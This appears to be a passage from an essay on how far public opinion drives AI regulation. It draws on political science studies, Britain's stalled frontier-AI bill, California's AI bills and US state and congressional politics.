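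Since the midterms, politicians have mostly made promises. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the 2025 chatbot hearing, now supports a nationwide moratorium on data centers. Representative Greg Casar wants the new Democratic majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and Trump can veto what it passes. The Cato Institute expects more from the states, whose legislators have introduced over 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions.

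### A British promise

In Britain, a popular policy has stalled even though the governing party promised it. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won a large majority, and the new government repeated its plan for frontier AI in its first King's Speech.

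In YouGov's poll for ControlAI, 87 percent of Britons wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe, so a lack of public support was not the obstacle to legislation. Parliament made creating sexually explicit deepfakes a crime that year, but the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill on the most powerful models.

*The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and they also wanted investment from American technology companies. Ignoring the 87 percent probably did them little political harm, because AI ranked low among important problems in the Seismic Foundation's survey. Superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone, so members of Parliament don't hear from its victims as they can from victims of deepfakes.

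### Why agreement does not show influence

The best-known American study of whether public opinion influences policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. The opinions of middle-income Americans predicted what the government did when considered alone, but had almost no effect once Gilens and Page accounted for the opinions of affluent people and the positions of interest groups.

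Critics reanalyzed the same data. Omar Bashir, and separately Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent, which does not look much like rule by the rich.

Both sides can explain the 90 percent. An official who followed only the rich would still have matched middle-class opinion nine times in ten, and the same is true in reverse. When two groups want nearly the same things, it is hard to tell from the data which of them the official was listening to.

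California's AI laws raise the same difficulty. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Anthropic endorsed the weaker law he signed a year later. Two bills are too few to tell whether the public's wishes became law only once part of the industry accepted them, or whether Newsom disliked the first bill for the reasons he gave, including its focus on the size of a model rather than how people use it.

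*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared public opinion and policy on 39 issues across the US states. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that got more public attention. If AI safety follows that pattern, a large majority that rarely thinks about the subject will have less effect on policy than its size suggests.

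Applying the same method to AI would be difficult because opinion hardly varies from state to state. The Cato Institute reports that 58 percent of voters in Ohio, 56 percent in Texas and 55 percent in Mississippi think AI will hurt society. If Ohio passes a strict law and Mississippi doesn't, a 3-point difference in opinion can't be the main reason. Researchers would do better to track whether individual legislators change position after a poll, a local campaign or a narrow win.

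Politicians can also respond before an election to avoid losing it. Slade and colleagues report that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had encouraged data centers to move to the state and then paused new connections to the power grid during an energy audit. He may have been worried about the grid, voters, or both. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium.
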